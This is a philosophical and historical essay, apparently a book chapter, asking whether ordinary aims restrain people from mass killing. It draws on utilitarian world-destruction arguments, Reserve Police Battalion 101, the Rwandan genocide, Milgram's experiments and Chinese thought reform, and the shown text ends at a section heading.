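In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) thinks that her aim is no safer. He gives happiness no moral weight, so he has a side in this dispute, but his argument doesn't depend on that. It builds on a point Dale Jamieson reported in 1984, that a traditional utilitarian apparently can't object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people, who would otherwise never have existed, replace them.

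Suppose the ruler can create new people as well as kill the three he has.

| What the ruler does | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the three alone | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Kills them and replaces them with nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kills them and creates three equally happy people | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Kills them and creates three slightly happier people | 170 | 80 | 90 |
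| Kills them and creates ten people | 500 | 300 | 200 |

On Knutsson's definition, a traditional utilitarian counts an act as right if no other available act has a better balance. So the ruler may kill the three or leave them alone if he can only make equally happy people, but he must kill them if he can make people who are even slightly happier.

If he must choose between leaving the three alone and creating the ten, the two theories reverse their verdicts. The negative utilitarian protects Ada, Ben and Cleo, because 300 units of suffering are worse than 80, and the traditional utilitarian has them killed for a better balance of happiness over suffering. Knutsson finds this killing harder to excuse than what Smart's ruler does. People can accept some killing that prevents something worse, such as a police officer shooting a man about to murder someone, but hardly anyone thinks it is all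 right to kill to create more happiness.

This argument counts happiness, so it doesn't share the premise that caused the problem in Smart's case. Its problem comes from the premise that it doesn't matter whose happiness it is. If Ada loses 80 units of happiness and a stranger who didn't exist before gains 80, the loss and the gain cancel out.

The woman's aim could also recommend killing people without replacing them if she expected the future to be bad enough. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart said that a traditional utilitarian would destroy the world only if he thought most creatures were more miserable than happy. Knutsson points out that a traditional utilitarian could favor destroying the world even if everyone alive today were happy, because the future could still be bad overall. If the descendants of Ada, Ben and Cleo were to have 200 more units of suffering than of happiness, the balance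 would be 80 − 200 = −120.

Counting animals' happiness could make the same difference. Knutsson cites an agricultural economist and an animal welfare expert who each rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave beef cattle 6 and 2 and caged hens −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat (3 and −8). These are only two people's judgments. Still, if a woman counts animals' happiness, her beliefs about hens' lives could determine whether the world's survival serves her aim.

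This doesn't mean that traditional utilitarians want to kill anybody. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written warmly about humanity one day being replaced by wiser and happier successors, first genetically improved people and eventually blissful robots. Knutsson suggests that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind. But Tännsjö's reasons for welcoming these successors don't explain why the change would have to be peaceful.

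### What the victims would lose

Ada might object that these totals leave out her point of view. She is looking forward to the rest of her life, and it doesn't comfort her that someone else would enjoy a better one.

The woman can allow for this and still count only happiness. She could consider gains and losses just for people who will exist whatever the ruler does. Killing the three would then leave them 80 units worse off in total, and creating the ten new people wouldn't make up for any of that loss, because they would not have been worse off if they had never existed. This blocks the replacement argument, but it doesn't protect Cleo, who has 30 more units of suffering than of happiness ahead of her and would, on this view, be better off dead. It also gives the woman no reason to avoid creating a child whose life would be nothing but pain, since that child doesn't exist yet either.

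Cleo may want to go on living anyway. She may have a daughter to bring up or a book to finish, or she may just not want to die. If the woman thinks this wish matters regardless of how happy Cleo will be, she values something besides happiness. Even someone who thinks only bad things count could add such a value, by treating an early death or a frustrated wish to live as bad in itself.

Turning that value into another total would still be risky. The aim of having as few frustrated wishes as possible could favor killing three people, because killing them frustrates three wishes to live, while leaving them alone may lead to generations of descendants, most of whom will also die before they want to.

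Knutsson raises a more basic doubt about whether there is any happiness to count. When he examines his own experiences, including his major accomplishments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call better than neutral. He thinks his disagreement with people who report real happiness is partly about what to call an experience, and he doesn't insist that they are mistaken. He isn't sure what more anyone can say. He also cites David Benatar, who argues that most people's lives are much worse than they think.

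Perhaps Benatar is right about some people. But anyone who killed because of such a view would be trusting a disputed theory about other people's lives over what those people say about their own lives. If the theory turned out to be false, the killer couldn't undo the killing.

### Limits on what anyone may do

Most people would probably answer both arguments by saying that Ada has a right not to be killed, whatever the totals are. This answer applies equally to Cleo, because it doesn't depend on how happy she is. But it adds a value other than happiness, and how a person holds that value matters.

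Suppose the ruler knows that fifty descendants of Ada, Ben and Cleo will be murdered. If he takes respect for rights to mean minimizing murders, he has a reason to murder the three now to prevent fifty murders later. Respect for rights limits what he may do only if he takes it to mean that he himself must not murder anyone, in which case he has no such reason.

Some utilitarians try to reach the same result from happiness alone. They say that an act is right if it has the best consequences, but that people bring about better consequences by training themselves to follow rules such as "don't kill" than by calculating each time. Someone who had absorbed that rule deeply enough would leave the weapon alone.

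Knutsson gives three reasons why this defense of the theory fails. Under the theory, killing everyone would still be right whenever it had the best results, even if a well-trained person refused to do it. The best training might also differ from person to person, and if only results matter, it may be best for at least one president or dictator to be ready to kill when enough is at stake. And if people should ever calculate the results before acting, they should surely do so when deciding the fate of the whole world.

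These are good objections to the theory, but they matter less for predicting what people will do. A woman who has made the rule part of her character may well refuse to kill even when her theory requires it. In that case the rule restrains her, and it would restrain her equally well if she had learned it from her family rather than from the theory.

### Why an attempt would probably make things worse

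Smart called his example fanciful. No real ruler can kill everyone painlessly or know what would have happened otherwise. A real attempt would almost certainly fail and leave behind injured, bereaved and terrified people. Someone who cares only about suffering therefore has a very strong reason not to try. Unlike the appeal to rights, this reply doesn't assume that anything besides suffering matters.

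It is harder to say whether there would be less suffering if humanity did disappear, and Knutsson lists considerations on both sides. Without people, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which starve or die of disease soon after birth, and nobody would be left to help them. If all animals died too, creatures that suffer might evolve again. People might also one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, but they might instead spread it there. Knutsson leaves the question open and argues only that negative utilitarians can use the reply as well as traditional ones can.

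He also thinks both have strong practical reasons to compromise with people who disagree with them, because compromising makes them more likely to achieve at least their most important goals. He adds a more unusual argument, which treats a person's choice as evidence about how similar people choose. If the woman decides to impose her values by killing everyone who doesn't share them, she should think it more likely that others who reason like her, perhaps on distant planets, are doing the same for values she would hate.

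Some of the people whom Smart's example seems to describe are among the firmest opponents of violence. They call their views "minimalist" because they hold that no amount of happiness for some can make up for the suffering of others. They accept that nothing would be wrong with an empty world, but they think the same of a world full of untroubled people, which almost everybody could help to bring about. They think a small group that tried to force its ideal on everyone else would mostly make enemies for its cause and leave the world more ruthless. They also see respect for life as one of the main protections against much worse suffering in future, so they recommend treating nonviolence as absolute in practice.

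Another reason they give for being so strict is that people are good at persuading themselves that their own case is the exception. This addresses a weakness in the argument from consequences. If the woman refuses to kill only because she expects an attempt to fail, she is in danger as soon as somebody convinces her that it would succeed. She is better protected if she has decided in advance not to trust such a conviction, much as Gandhi was when he swore to stop after five pills. But this works only if she keeps to her decision even when breaking it looks like the kindest thing to do.

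### The bombing in Palm Springs

At least one man who thought people should not create life has turned to violence. On 17 May 2025 the 25-year-old bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The head of the FBI's Los Angeles office called it "an intentional act of terrorism" and said the FBI believed the clinic was the target, according to TRT World's *One killed as bomb explodes near California reproductive health clinic*.

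In June the Department of Justice announced charges against a second man, who died before he could stand trial (*Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*). Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) reported for the Associated Press that, according to the authorities, the two had met in fringe online forums through their shared beliefs against human procreation (*Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*). The US Attorney in Los Angeles said officials believed an "anti-pro-life ideology" motivated the choice of target (Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti life ideology charged with helping*). He seems to have meant opposition to bringing people into existence rather than support for legal abortion.

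These statements don't establish that the bomber reasoned like Smart's ruler. Someone can oppose procreation to spare people suffering, but also out of contempt for them or despair about his own life. The day after the attack, the FBI described the bomber's ideology as nihilistic, according to ekriti.gr's report *Επίθεση σε κλινική στην Καλιφόρνια*. Nihilism usually means the belief that nothing matters, which conflicts with the negative utilitarian's belief that suffering matters enormously.

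Only the bomber died, so the bombing wasn't a catastrophic act in the sense used here. It is evidence that a person with such beliefs can try to kill, but one case can't show how often this happens. Presumably most people who think it wrong to have children simply don't have any.

The attack achieved very little, even by the bomber's own standards. The clinic said its eggs and embryos were undamaged. It was operating from a temporary site before the end of the month, and in February 2026 the city's planning commission voted unanimously to let it rebuild in the same place with better security (Reyes and Lawson (2026), in *Planning Commission approves permit to rebuild fertility clinic damaged in Palm Springs*).

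### Whether several aims are safer than one

Smart's ruler and the ruler who replaces people each have a single aim and pursue it even when that means killing. Yudkowsky thinks people have more than one aim. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* he lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among the things he values for their own sake. He grants that happiness plays a part in most decisions, but says it could be the only terminal value only if no other result ever mattered.

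He thinks that feelings have value and that some things have no value without them. For example, he sees no value in a screen showing beautiful pictures in a locked room where no one will ever see them. He also cares whether people got where they are by their own efforts or because someone secretly manipulated them, even if they would never find out.

If the woman is like this, she has many more reasons to reject Smart's ruler, since his weapon would end science, friendship and everything else on the list. She also has a new reason to object to the replacement, because Ada, Ben and Cleo never agreed to it. But if she just adds this reason to the total, it can be outweighed. Suppose she counts the violation of their freedom as −50. Killing them to make room for three slightly happier people is then worth 90 − 50 = 40. Leaving them alone is worth 80, so she refuses. Killing them to make room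 for the ten is worth 200 − 50 = 150, so she kills them.

A theory with more than one value can have the same problem. Knutsson describes one in which both well-being and beauty matter, and courage is a virtue people should have whatever the consequences. This theory could still require someone to replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one, as long as they could do so courageously. Having more aims can also give people more reasons to kill. People have killed for freedom and for love, and those who took part in massacres have often said they were doing their duty.

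In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gives another reason not to rely on numbers. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but no sense of boredom, and that spends eternity repeating one excellent experience. Another mind enjoys feeling that it has made discoveries and helped its friends, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Each lacks only one thing, and he thinks each would produce a future with almost nothing of worth. He says more than one such loss would be this serious, though not every loss would be.

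If he is right, when a person loses one value, their other values won't necessarily prevent the harm it prevented. A woman who had stopped caring whether strangers lived or died might still love music, her freedom and her friends, and none of these need stop her from killing strangers. Gandhi's honesty could help him only because he had made a promise about the pills. Without that promise, he could have become a murderer while remaining honest.

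Yudkowsky, though, is writing about minds powerful enough to shape the whole future, and his standard example is a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. An ordinary woman who lost her sense of boredom would probably be dull but harmless. Her friends would argue with her, her neighbours would get in her way, and she couldn't carry any of her aims to its limit.

Having several aims is probably safer than having one for most people most of the time, because an act as extreme as killing everybody is likely to conflict with more than one of them. The protection is much stronger if one of the aims is a refusal to kill that the person doesn't weigh against the others. But she may then have to turn down a world she believes would be happier.

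## What people with ordinary aims did in mass killings

The woman claims that her present aims would keep her from a catastrophic act. Her critic has so far relied mostly on imaginary pills and imaginary rulers to challenge this. A more realistic test is to look at what people did in historical mass killings when, as far as anyone can tell, they wanted ordinary things and had nothing wrong with their brains.

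The woman talks about killing millions, but hardly anyone ever has to decide whether to do that. Killing on that scale takes thousands of people, most of whom do a small part. She is much more likely to have to decide whether to do one of those small parts.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In June 1942 a battalion of about 500 German policemen left Hamburg for occupied Poland. In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) pieced together what they did there from investigators' interviews with 210 of them in the 1960s and early 1970s. Most were reservists the army considered too old for the front, and their average age was 39. They had been dock workers, truck drivers, waiters and salesmen, and many had families. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all had grown up before it took power, and most came from a city and a social class that had been relatively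 hostile to it.

On 13 July the battalion drove to Józefów, a village where about 1,800 Jews lived. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his men with tears in his eyes that they had to send the young Jewish men to a work camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said that he didn't like the order either, but that remembering the bombs falling on women and children in Germany might help them. Then he said any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. One man did. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others then stepped forward, bringing the total to roughly one man in forty.

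More men got out of the shooting during the day. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, and some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. In the forest each policeman walked beside the person he was about to shoot. One man shot an old woman and couldn't go on. Another shot three people, then fired past the fourth, ran into the trees and vomited. But most of the men kept shooting until dusk and lost count of how many people they killed. In *Ordinary Men* (2024), Browning estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the battalion killed, although almost all of them were horrified and disgusted at first.

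That evening the men drank heavily and hardly spoke. Over the following months the work became easier. They forced Jews onto trains to the Treblinka death camp and searched the forests for anyone who had escaped. Some who had been sickened at Józefów later volunteered for firing squads. By the usual estimate, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and deported at least 45,000 more to Treblinka.

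### Why so few stepped out

After the war, men accused of such killings usually said they would have been shot or sent to a concentration camp if they had refused. Browning replies that in hundreds of trials no defendant or lawyer could document a single such case. The men at Józefów had also just watched Trapp protect the first man who accepted his offer. Many of them later claimed they hadn't heard the offer or couldn't remember it.

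Browning also considers whether indoctrination had brainwashed the men. The police gave them regular lessons on race and politics, but the surviving teaching material is dull, and much of it, such as a pamphlet promoting early marriage and large families, was unsuitable for middle-aged reservists. The most thorough pamphlet appeared in 1943, when the battalion had already killed or deported nearly all the Jews in its area. Years of propaganda had probably strengthened the men's contempt for Jews, but Browning doesn't believe such material could have left them unable to think for themselves.

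He gives more weight to conformity. The battalion had to carry out the shooting with or without any particular man, so anyone who refused left a horrible job to his comrades and risked their contempt in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to. Refusing could also look like a moral reproach, which most of those who refused tried to avoid by saying they were too weak to shoot. One man who shot said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think he was a coward, and another said he had been a coward for not daring to refuse.

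The aims in these explanations are ordinary. The men wanted their comrades' respect and wanted to do their share, and some wanted promotion. The woman probably wants similar things from the people she works with. A person can kill strangers for such reasons without wanting them dead, if he cares too little about them or thinks he can't help them.

One policeman explained that he had believed he could cope, and that the Jews were not going to escape "without me" either. Suppose he valued a victim's life at 1,000 and his comrades' respect at 10. If refusing would have raised a victim's chance of surviving by even 2 percentage points, it would have been worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and he should have refused. But if the victim was certain to die anyway, refusing would have gained nothing and lost him his comrades' respect. So even a man who cared far more about the victims than about his reputation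 could decide to shoot. He would have refused if he had also cared enough about not killing them himself.

He may have made up this reason afterwards, and it was only partly true. By mid-morning the officers were worried they wouldn't finish before nightfall, so they called in more men to shoot. If every man who thought his own refusal would make no difference had refused, the battalion might not have finished the massacre that day.

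### Goldhagen's rival explanation

Daniel Goldhagen, who wrote *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, thinks the men had no moral reluctance to overcome. He and Browning debated the question at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which published their papers as *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (1996). Goldhagen argues that by the end of the nineteenth century most Germans took it for granted that Jews were evil by nature, immensely powerful and dangerous to Germany. He quotes Melita Maschmann, a former member of the Hitler Youth, who said that as a child she had accepted on the word of adults that Jews were wicked, just as she accepted that the earth was round. He says people who believed this thought killing Jews was just and necessary.

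His best evidence is that the killers often did more than they were ordered to. A member of Battalion 101 testified that so many men volunteered for execution squads that some had to stay behind. Other members ordered copies of photographs of its operations. During a forced march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war, an adjutant of the SS leader Heinrich Himmler told the guards to stop killing Jews. Over the three-week march, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 other prisoners. Obedience can't explain this, and a wish to fit in doesn't explain why the guards singled out the Jewish women.

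Browning answers with the testimony of Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in present-day Belarus. Rufeisen saw enthusiastic killers there, but three of the thirteen Germans consistently stayed away from the killing of Jews, and nobody bothered them about it. He had the impression that the men thought of these killings as dirty. Battalion 101 also included fourteen young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany. A German witness remembered that they took part in every operation after Józefów. Two of them later described their service and mentioned every small act of resistance they could, but neither claimed to have refused to shoot Jews. Browning infers that the Luxembourgers behaved like the Germans. This is a reasonable guess, though it rests on one witness and on what two other men left out.

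The battalion also killed people who weren't Jewish. One evening in January 1943, some of its men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, where only the oldest inhabitants had stayed behind, shot twelve to fifteen of them and burned the village down. While there, they learned that the policeman was only wounded, and afterwards they went to the cinema.

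Goldhagen's explanation accounts better for the cruelty and the choice of victims, and Browning's for the vomiting, the refusals and the killers who were not German. Both could be right, about different men or about different motives in the same man. If Goldhagen is right, the woman's beliefs protect her, because she doesn't think any group of people is evil by nature. Her wish to be happy would have protected her no better than it protected the Germans. This makes his view less reassuring than it first seems, because she probably took many of her beliefs from the adults around her, as Maschmann did.

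### Killers in Rwanda

In 1994, after the assassination of Rwanda's president, members of the government organised the killing of the country's Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 people died in about a hundred days. Soldiers and militias did much of the killing, but so did farmers from the Hutu majority, who often attacked in groups and sometimes killed their neighbours.

In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, the political scientist Scott Straus (2004) estimated that there were between 175,000 and 210,000, or 14 to 17 per cent of Hutu men between 18 and 54. He interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, selecting them at random where he could. All had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, so they had less reason to lie than prisoners awaiting trial. He asked how many people had been in their group and how wide an area the group came from. On average, each attack involved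 22 people from a single *cellule*, the smallest unit of local government. Straus calculated that there had been genocide in about 5,852 of these units, and multiplying the two figures gave a first estimate of 128,744 people. He then adjusted this for soldiers, for groups whose members changed from day to day and for places with few attacks.

Later research gives a similar figure. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) uses the records of about 1.6 million trials in Rwanda's community courts to estimate that the courts found between 229,069 and 234,155 people guilty of violence, and more than 600,000 others guilty only of property crimes. The median age across both groups was 34, so most were not the young militiamen of popular accounts.

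Straus's prisoners admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. If that is roughly true of 180,000 ordinary participants, they killed about 126,000 people, a quarter of the dead. The other 20,000 or so participants, mostly soldiers, militiamen and especially eager civilians, would have killed the rest. Straus treats these numbers as illustrative. By these numbers, many participants in the genocide may never have killed anyone themselves, though they went along with groups that did. Only one man in his sample said he had attacked alone.

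Most Rwandan participants seem to have been more afraid of other Hutus than of the Tutsi, while the advance of a Tutsi-led rebel army and the president's death were important to the local leaders who started the killing (*Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide*, 2007). Straus treats ethnicity mainly as a background condition. Participants had reason to fear other Hutus, because the killers also murdered Hutus who refused to take part. The policemen at Józefów, by contrast, risked little more than contempt and a worse career if they refused. Frankfurt counts staying alive among the things people cannot help caring about, and in Rwanda that wish could lead someone to join a killing party.

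Prisoners have obvious reasons to say they acted out of fear. Straus warns that their answers about motives are among the most open to distortion, and that his sample contains too few of the worst killers, many of whom had died, fled or refused to confess. In *Studying Perpetrators* (2017), he asks whether social scientists can understand acts of killing and mutilation at all. Caspar analysed interviews with former perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia and reports that many said they had simply followed orders, though coercion, fear for their lives, conformity and propaganda also played a part. Following orders is also a convenient explanation, since it puts the blame on somebody else.

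### Milgram's experiments

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience in controlled experiments. He told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning, and an experimenter instructed them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and the man was an actor who complained, screamed, begged for help and finally fell silent. Browning summarises the results of several versions of the experiment.

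| Situation | How many continued to the strongest shocks |
|---|---|
| The volunteer hears the victim | About two-thirds |
| The volunteer hears and sees the victim | 40% |
| The volunteer has to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Someone without authority gives the orders | None |
| The volunteer only assists, and somebody else gives the shocks | Nearly all |
| Other members of the volunteer's group refuse to go on | About 10% |

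When the volunteers could choose the strength of the shock, all but a few kept it to the minimum. This is good evidence for the woman's view, because it suggests that hardly anyone wanted to hurt the man. But the same kind of people hurt him as badly as they could when an experimenter asked them to.

Later researchers have usually stopped the experiment early to avoid distressing the volunteers. Jerry Burger ended his version soon after the victim first demanded to be let out, and found that most people were prepared to continue. A Polish team led by Dariusz Doliński also found high obedience. These studies suggest that Milgram's results weren't peculiar to his time, although they can't show how many people would have gone on to the end.

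Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will and feel responsible only for doing the job well. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher instead propose "engaged followership", in which people gave the shocks because they believed in science and wanted to help the experimenter. They point out that volunteers tended to rebel when the experimenter told them they had no choice, and were more willing to continue when he said that the experiment required it.

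The difference matters for whether a person's aims can act as an anchor. If Milgram is right, a volunteer was hardly acting on her own aims while she gave the shocks, and reminding her of them might have stopped her. If Haslam and Reicher are right, she was acting on her aims the whole time, and gave the shocks because of one of them, a respectable wish to contribute to knowledge. Milgram partly agrees with them, since he thought a justifying ideology was vital for willing obedience because it lets a person see what he does as "serving a desirable end".

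The experiments are a limited guide to Józefów. The experimenter assured volunteers that the shocks would do no lasting damage, whereas the policemen knew they were killing people. Trapp was also a very weak authority, who wept and invited men to leave. Browning therefore thinks conformity mattered more than obedience there, and he doubts that anyone could reproduce the bond between comrades in a laboratory.

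### How killing is made to fit a person's aims

Most of these people had presumably learned that murder was wrong. The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people can keep such a standard and still avoid reproaching themselves when they break it. He called this "moral disengagement", and the policemen's testimony provides examples of several of its forms:

- **Justifying the act.** Trapp asked his men to think of the bombs falling on German women and children.
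- **Using a milder word.** The policemen called the murder of a village's inhabitants an "action".
- **Passing responsibility upwards.** Trapp spent the day in tears, complaining about his orders, but said that "orders were orders".
- **Sharing responsibility out.** Men who had surrounded a ghetto while others drove its inhabitants onto the trains said they had only been "in the police cordon".
- **Denying that the victims are human.** One killer whom Goldhagen quotes said his unit had not acknowledged the Jew as a human being.

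In *Virtuous Violence*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that violent people usually don't need to silence their consciences, because they feel that the violence is morally right or even required of them. A man may beat his son because he thinks a good father must, or kill his sister's attacker because he thinks he would wrong her by doing nothing. Fiske and Rai count protecting one's group, obeying a legitimate leader and getting even for an injury as moral motives, but they don't claim that the resulting violence is right.

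Some of the evidence from the Holocaust fits their view well. Otto Ohlendorf, whose unit murdered tens of thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union, later wrote to his wife that they had been fighting demons, and asked what else they could have done. Even the men who refused to shoot at Józefów usually called themselves weak, as if killing were a duty that a stronger man would have done. But the men who did shoot were bitter and avoided talking about it, and people who are proud of having done their duty don't usually behave that way. Bandura's account seems to fit these men better. The reasons killers give may also be excuses, since a man who killed for money or promotion may still say that he did it for his country.

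In *The Nazi Conscience*, the historian Claudia Koonz explains how a whole society could come to see killing in this way. She argues that the Nazis offered Germans a morality of loyalty, sacrifice and service, rather than simply encouraging them to ignore morality. This morality applied only among ethnic Germans, so someone who accepted it could be generous to his neighbours, feel guilty about his failings and believe he owed nothing to the Jewish family across the street. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard, 2014) finds that certain justifications for mass killing recur across cases, so the Nazis were not unique in needing to present it as right.

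Someone who accepted this morality resembles Kant's prosperous man, though that man had at least resolved to take nothing from the people he ignored. Koonz's account also shows why a wish to be good may not protect the woman if others have taught her whom she must be good to. The men of Battalion 101 had less excuse in this respect than a teenager like Maschmann, because they were old enough to remember a different morality.

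### The people who refused and the people who suffered

Some people in these settings did not take part in the killing. A reserve lieutenant in Battalion 101, whom Browning calls Buchmann, said on the evening before the Józefów massacre that he couldn't take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He later told his commander, Trapp, that he would not join any operation against Jews unless explicitly ordered to. Trapp protected him, and he received a promotion after he returned to Hamburg. Other men who refused got extra guard duty and insults. In Rwanda, Straus estimates that at least 83 per cent of adult Hutu men took no part in the violence, though many of them may never have had to choose.

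Buchmann and another man who refused explained that they had businesses or trades to return to, so they didn't need a career in the police. Buchmann added that he had known many Jews through his work. Both men may have had stronger moral reasons than they gave. Browning suspects that Buchmann emphasised his career so that prosecutors wouldn't use his example against his former comrades. But neither man said he had refused because he wanted to be happy. Shortly before Buchmann went home, though, when Trapp wasn't there to protect him, he obeyed an order from the local security police and led his men to a shooting.

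Many killers suffered. A captain in Reserve Police Battalion 101 had stomach cramps so severe that he had to stay in bed, and the historian Christopher Browning thinks the killings were at least part of the cause. After the massacre at Józefów, another man woke from a nightmare firing his gun at the ceiling. The psychologist Rachel MacNair has argued that killing can itself cause symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which she calls "perpetration-induced traumatic stress". These are good reasons to think that people who kill often damage their own happiness.

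But this unhappiness did little to help the victims. It mostly came after the first shots, too late for the men to undo what they had done. The captain hid his illness because he was afraid of losing his command. Other men drank, and one who didn't drink said that such a life would have been unbearable sober. At several of the later massacres, other units did most of the shooting, and at Treblinka the killing took place out of the policemen's sight. They later spoke of their own part in it with surprising detachment. With these changes, the men suffered less and the killing went faster. Some even came to like killing, including Lieutenant Gnade, who had once hurried his men away from Minsk so that they wouldn't have to take part in a massacre.

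Such people rarely kill in ordinary circumstances, which is the best point in the woman's favour. The men of Battalion 101 had led fairly unremarkable lives before the war, and almost all went home after it. Many stayed in the police. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, fourteen of them stood trial in Hamburg in 1967 and five received prison sentences, which the courts later reduced. So the woman is probably right that she won't kill anyone in the life she has now. But the present-aims claim is that her aims would stop her, and these men may have lived peacefully at least as much because nobody was asking them to kill as because of their aims.

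### Whether their values changed or only their beliefs

Some killers, like the brother who withholds the penicillin, seem to have acted on a false belief. One policeman said he had believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals and had caused Germany's decline, so it never occurred to him that his orders could be unjust. Another man realised after the war that the propaganda was all "a base lie", and that the Germans had been their own misfortune. He could judge what he had done as soon as he gave up the belief, which suggests that he had kept the values needed to judge it.

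The man who killed because he was afraid of looking like a coward didn't need a false belief about Jews to do it. He could have known the woman in front of him was harmless and wanted her to live, but wanted his comrades' respect more at that moment. His terminal values need not have changed. He had probably always cared more about the people around him than about strangers, but before that morning this had never led to a stranger's death.

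Gnade is the most likely case of a real change in values, because he came to enjoy something he had once tried to avoid. The men who vomited at Józefów and later volunteered are harder to interpret. They may have stopped caring about the victims, or they may never have cared much and got used to the blood. The interviews can't show which, because investigators conducted them about twenty years later and the men had good reason to hide what they had felt.

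The policemen's motives made no difference to the people they shot in the forest. A policeman who pitied the woman he was walking beside used his bayonet as a guide for aiming at her neck, and so did one who hated her. If he killed because of a false belief, somebody might have talked him out of it beforehand, which would have been much harder if he had come to want Jews dead for its own sake. But nobody did that at Józefów, and his wish for a happy life, which he had probably brought from Hamburg, didn't stop him from firing.

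## Whether brainwashing can replace a person's deeper aims

The policemen at Józefów killed without anyone first changing their characters. The woman's critic, by contrast, asks what she would want after a year with people trying to brainwash her. He thinks her captors could replace her concern for other people, and perhaps even her wish to be happy, with something else. The best evidence comes from people who went through the treatment that the word "brainwashing" was coined to describe.

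### The prisoners who stayed in China

According to *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, the American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 as a translation of the Chinese *hsi nao*, "to wash the brain". Hunter claimed that Russian and Chinese psychologists could manipulate minds by combining modern technology with the theories of Ivan Pavlov, who had trained dogs to salivate at a signal. *On ‘modified human agents’* suggests that the word might never have caught on without the Korean War. In 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed to waging germ warfare against North Korea. After the armistice in 1953, 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner chose to go to China instead of returning home.

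The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners on their return and concluded in *Coercive Persuasion* that the feared "brainwashing" was closer to intensive indoctrination. His shorter work, *Brainwashing*, describes the camps. Chinese soldiers often shook their captives' hands and congratulated them on their liberation, but food, shelter and medicine were so scarce that more than 40 per cent of the prisoners died within six months. In the permanent camps that followed, the Chinese separated officers from their men, recruited so many informers that nobody could trust his friends, and delivered letters only if they contained bad news or nothing important. A prisoner who cooperated might get fresh fruit, cigarettes or a peace dove to wear on his lapel. Everyone had to attend lectures, but claims such as that very few Americans owned cars were unlikely to persuade many prisoners.

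Between 10 and 70 per cent of the American prisoners collaborated at least once, depending on what counts as collaboration. Some signed peace petitions and others made broadcasts, but virtually none became Communists. Schein thinks most were trying to survive in a place where it was hard to tell what would count as disloyalty. The psychologist Albert Biderman explained the germ warfare confessions in a similar way, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman*. Interrogators kept men freezing cold or wouldn't let them sleep, and the men said whatever they thought would make it stop.

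The 21 Americans who went to China are harder to explain, but they were only about one in 200 of the Americans who survived the camps. Some had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear a court martial. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, said he wanted an education and a life without racial discrimination. He returned to the United States in 1966. A man who wanted these things could choose China without anyone having changed his deeper aims, if he believed he was more likely to find them there.

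### How thought reform worked

Some Western civilians in Chinese prisons were under much greater pressure. The Communists called the treatment "thought reform", and they applied milder versions of it to their own population. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, studied 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through it, most of whom he met in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He divides what happened to the Westerners into twelve steps:

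1. The captors attack the prisoner's sense of who he is. If he says that he is a doctor and not a spy, they punish him for being insincere.
2. Everyone around him treats him as guilty, until he feels guilty without knowing what he has done.
3. They make him denounce his friends and colleagues, so that he betrays his own standards too.
4. He breaks down. Some prisoners hear voices or try to kill themselves.
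5. The captors suddenly become kind. On Christmas Day one priest found the judges offering him tea and cigarettes and asking him for a really good confession.
6. He feels driven to confess, and he confesses to anything that might sound like a crime.
7. He learns to attach his guilt to real events. A casual remark about an approaching army becomes espionage.
8. He comes to see his whole life as shameful by the standards of his own ideals.
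9. His cellmates and the officials begin to accept him, and he feels at home among them.
10. He writes a final confession, often a short one, and at least partly believes it.
11. He is "reborn" as a doctor or a priest who sympathises with Communism.
12. The authorities expel him from China, and he finds that he belongs in neither world.

Schein describes the same process in two phases. During "unfreezing", the prison wears down the prisoner's health, his ties to other people and his good opinion of himself. During "changing", he discovers that he can escape his misery by judging his life as his captors do.

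Schein thought the other prisoners in the cell were the most important influence. A Westerner usually shared it with several Chinese prisoners who had made more progress, and who believed he would hold the whole cell back until he caught up. They insulted him day and night and sometimes hit him, and if he was in chains he needed their help to eat. But when he realised that they were sincerely trying to reform themselves, he began to feel guilty for hating them and to want to understand their point of view.

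### How many people changed, and for how long

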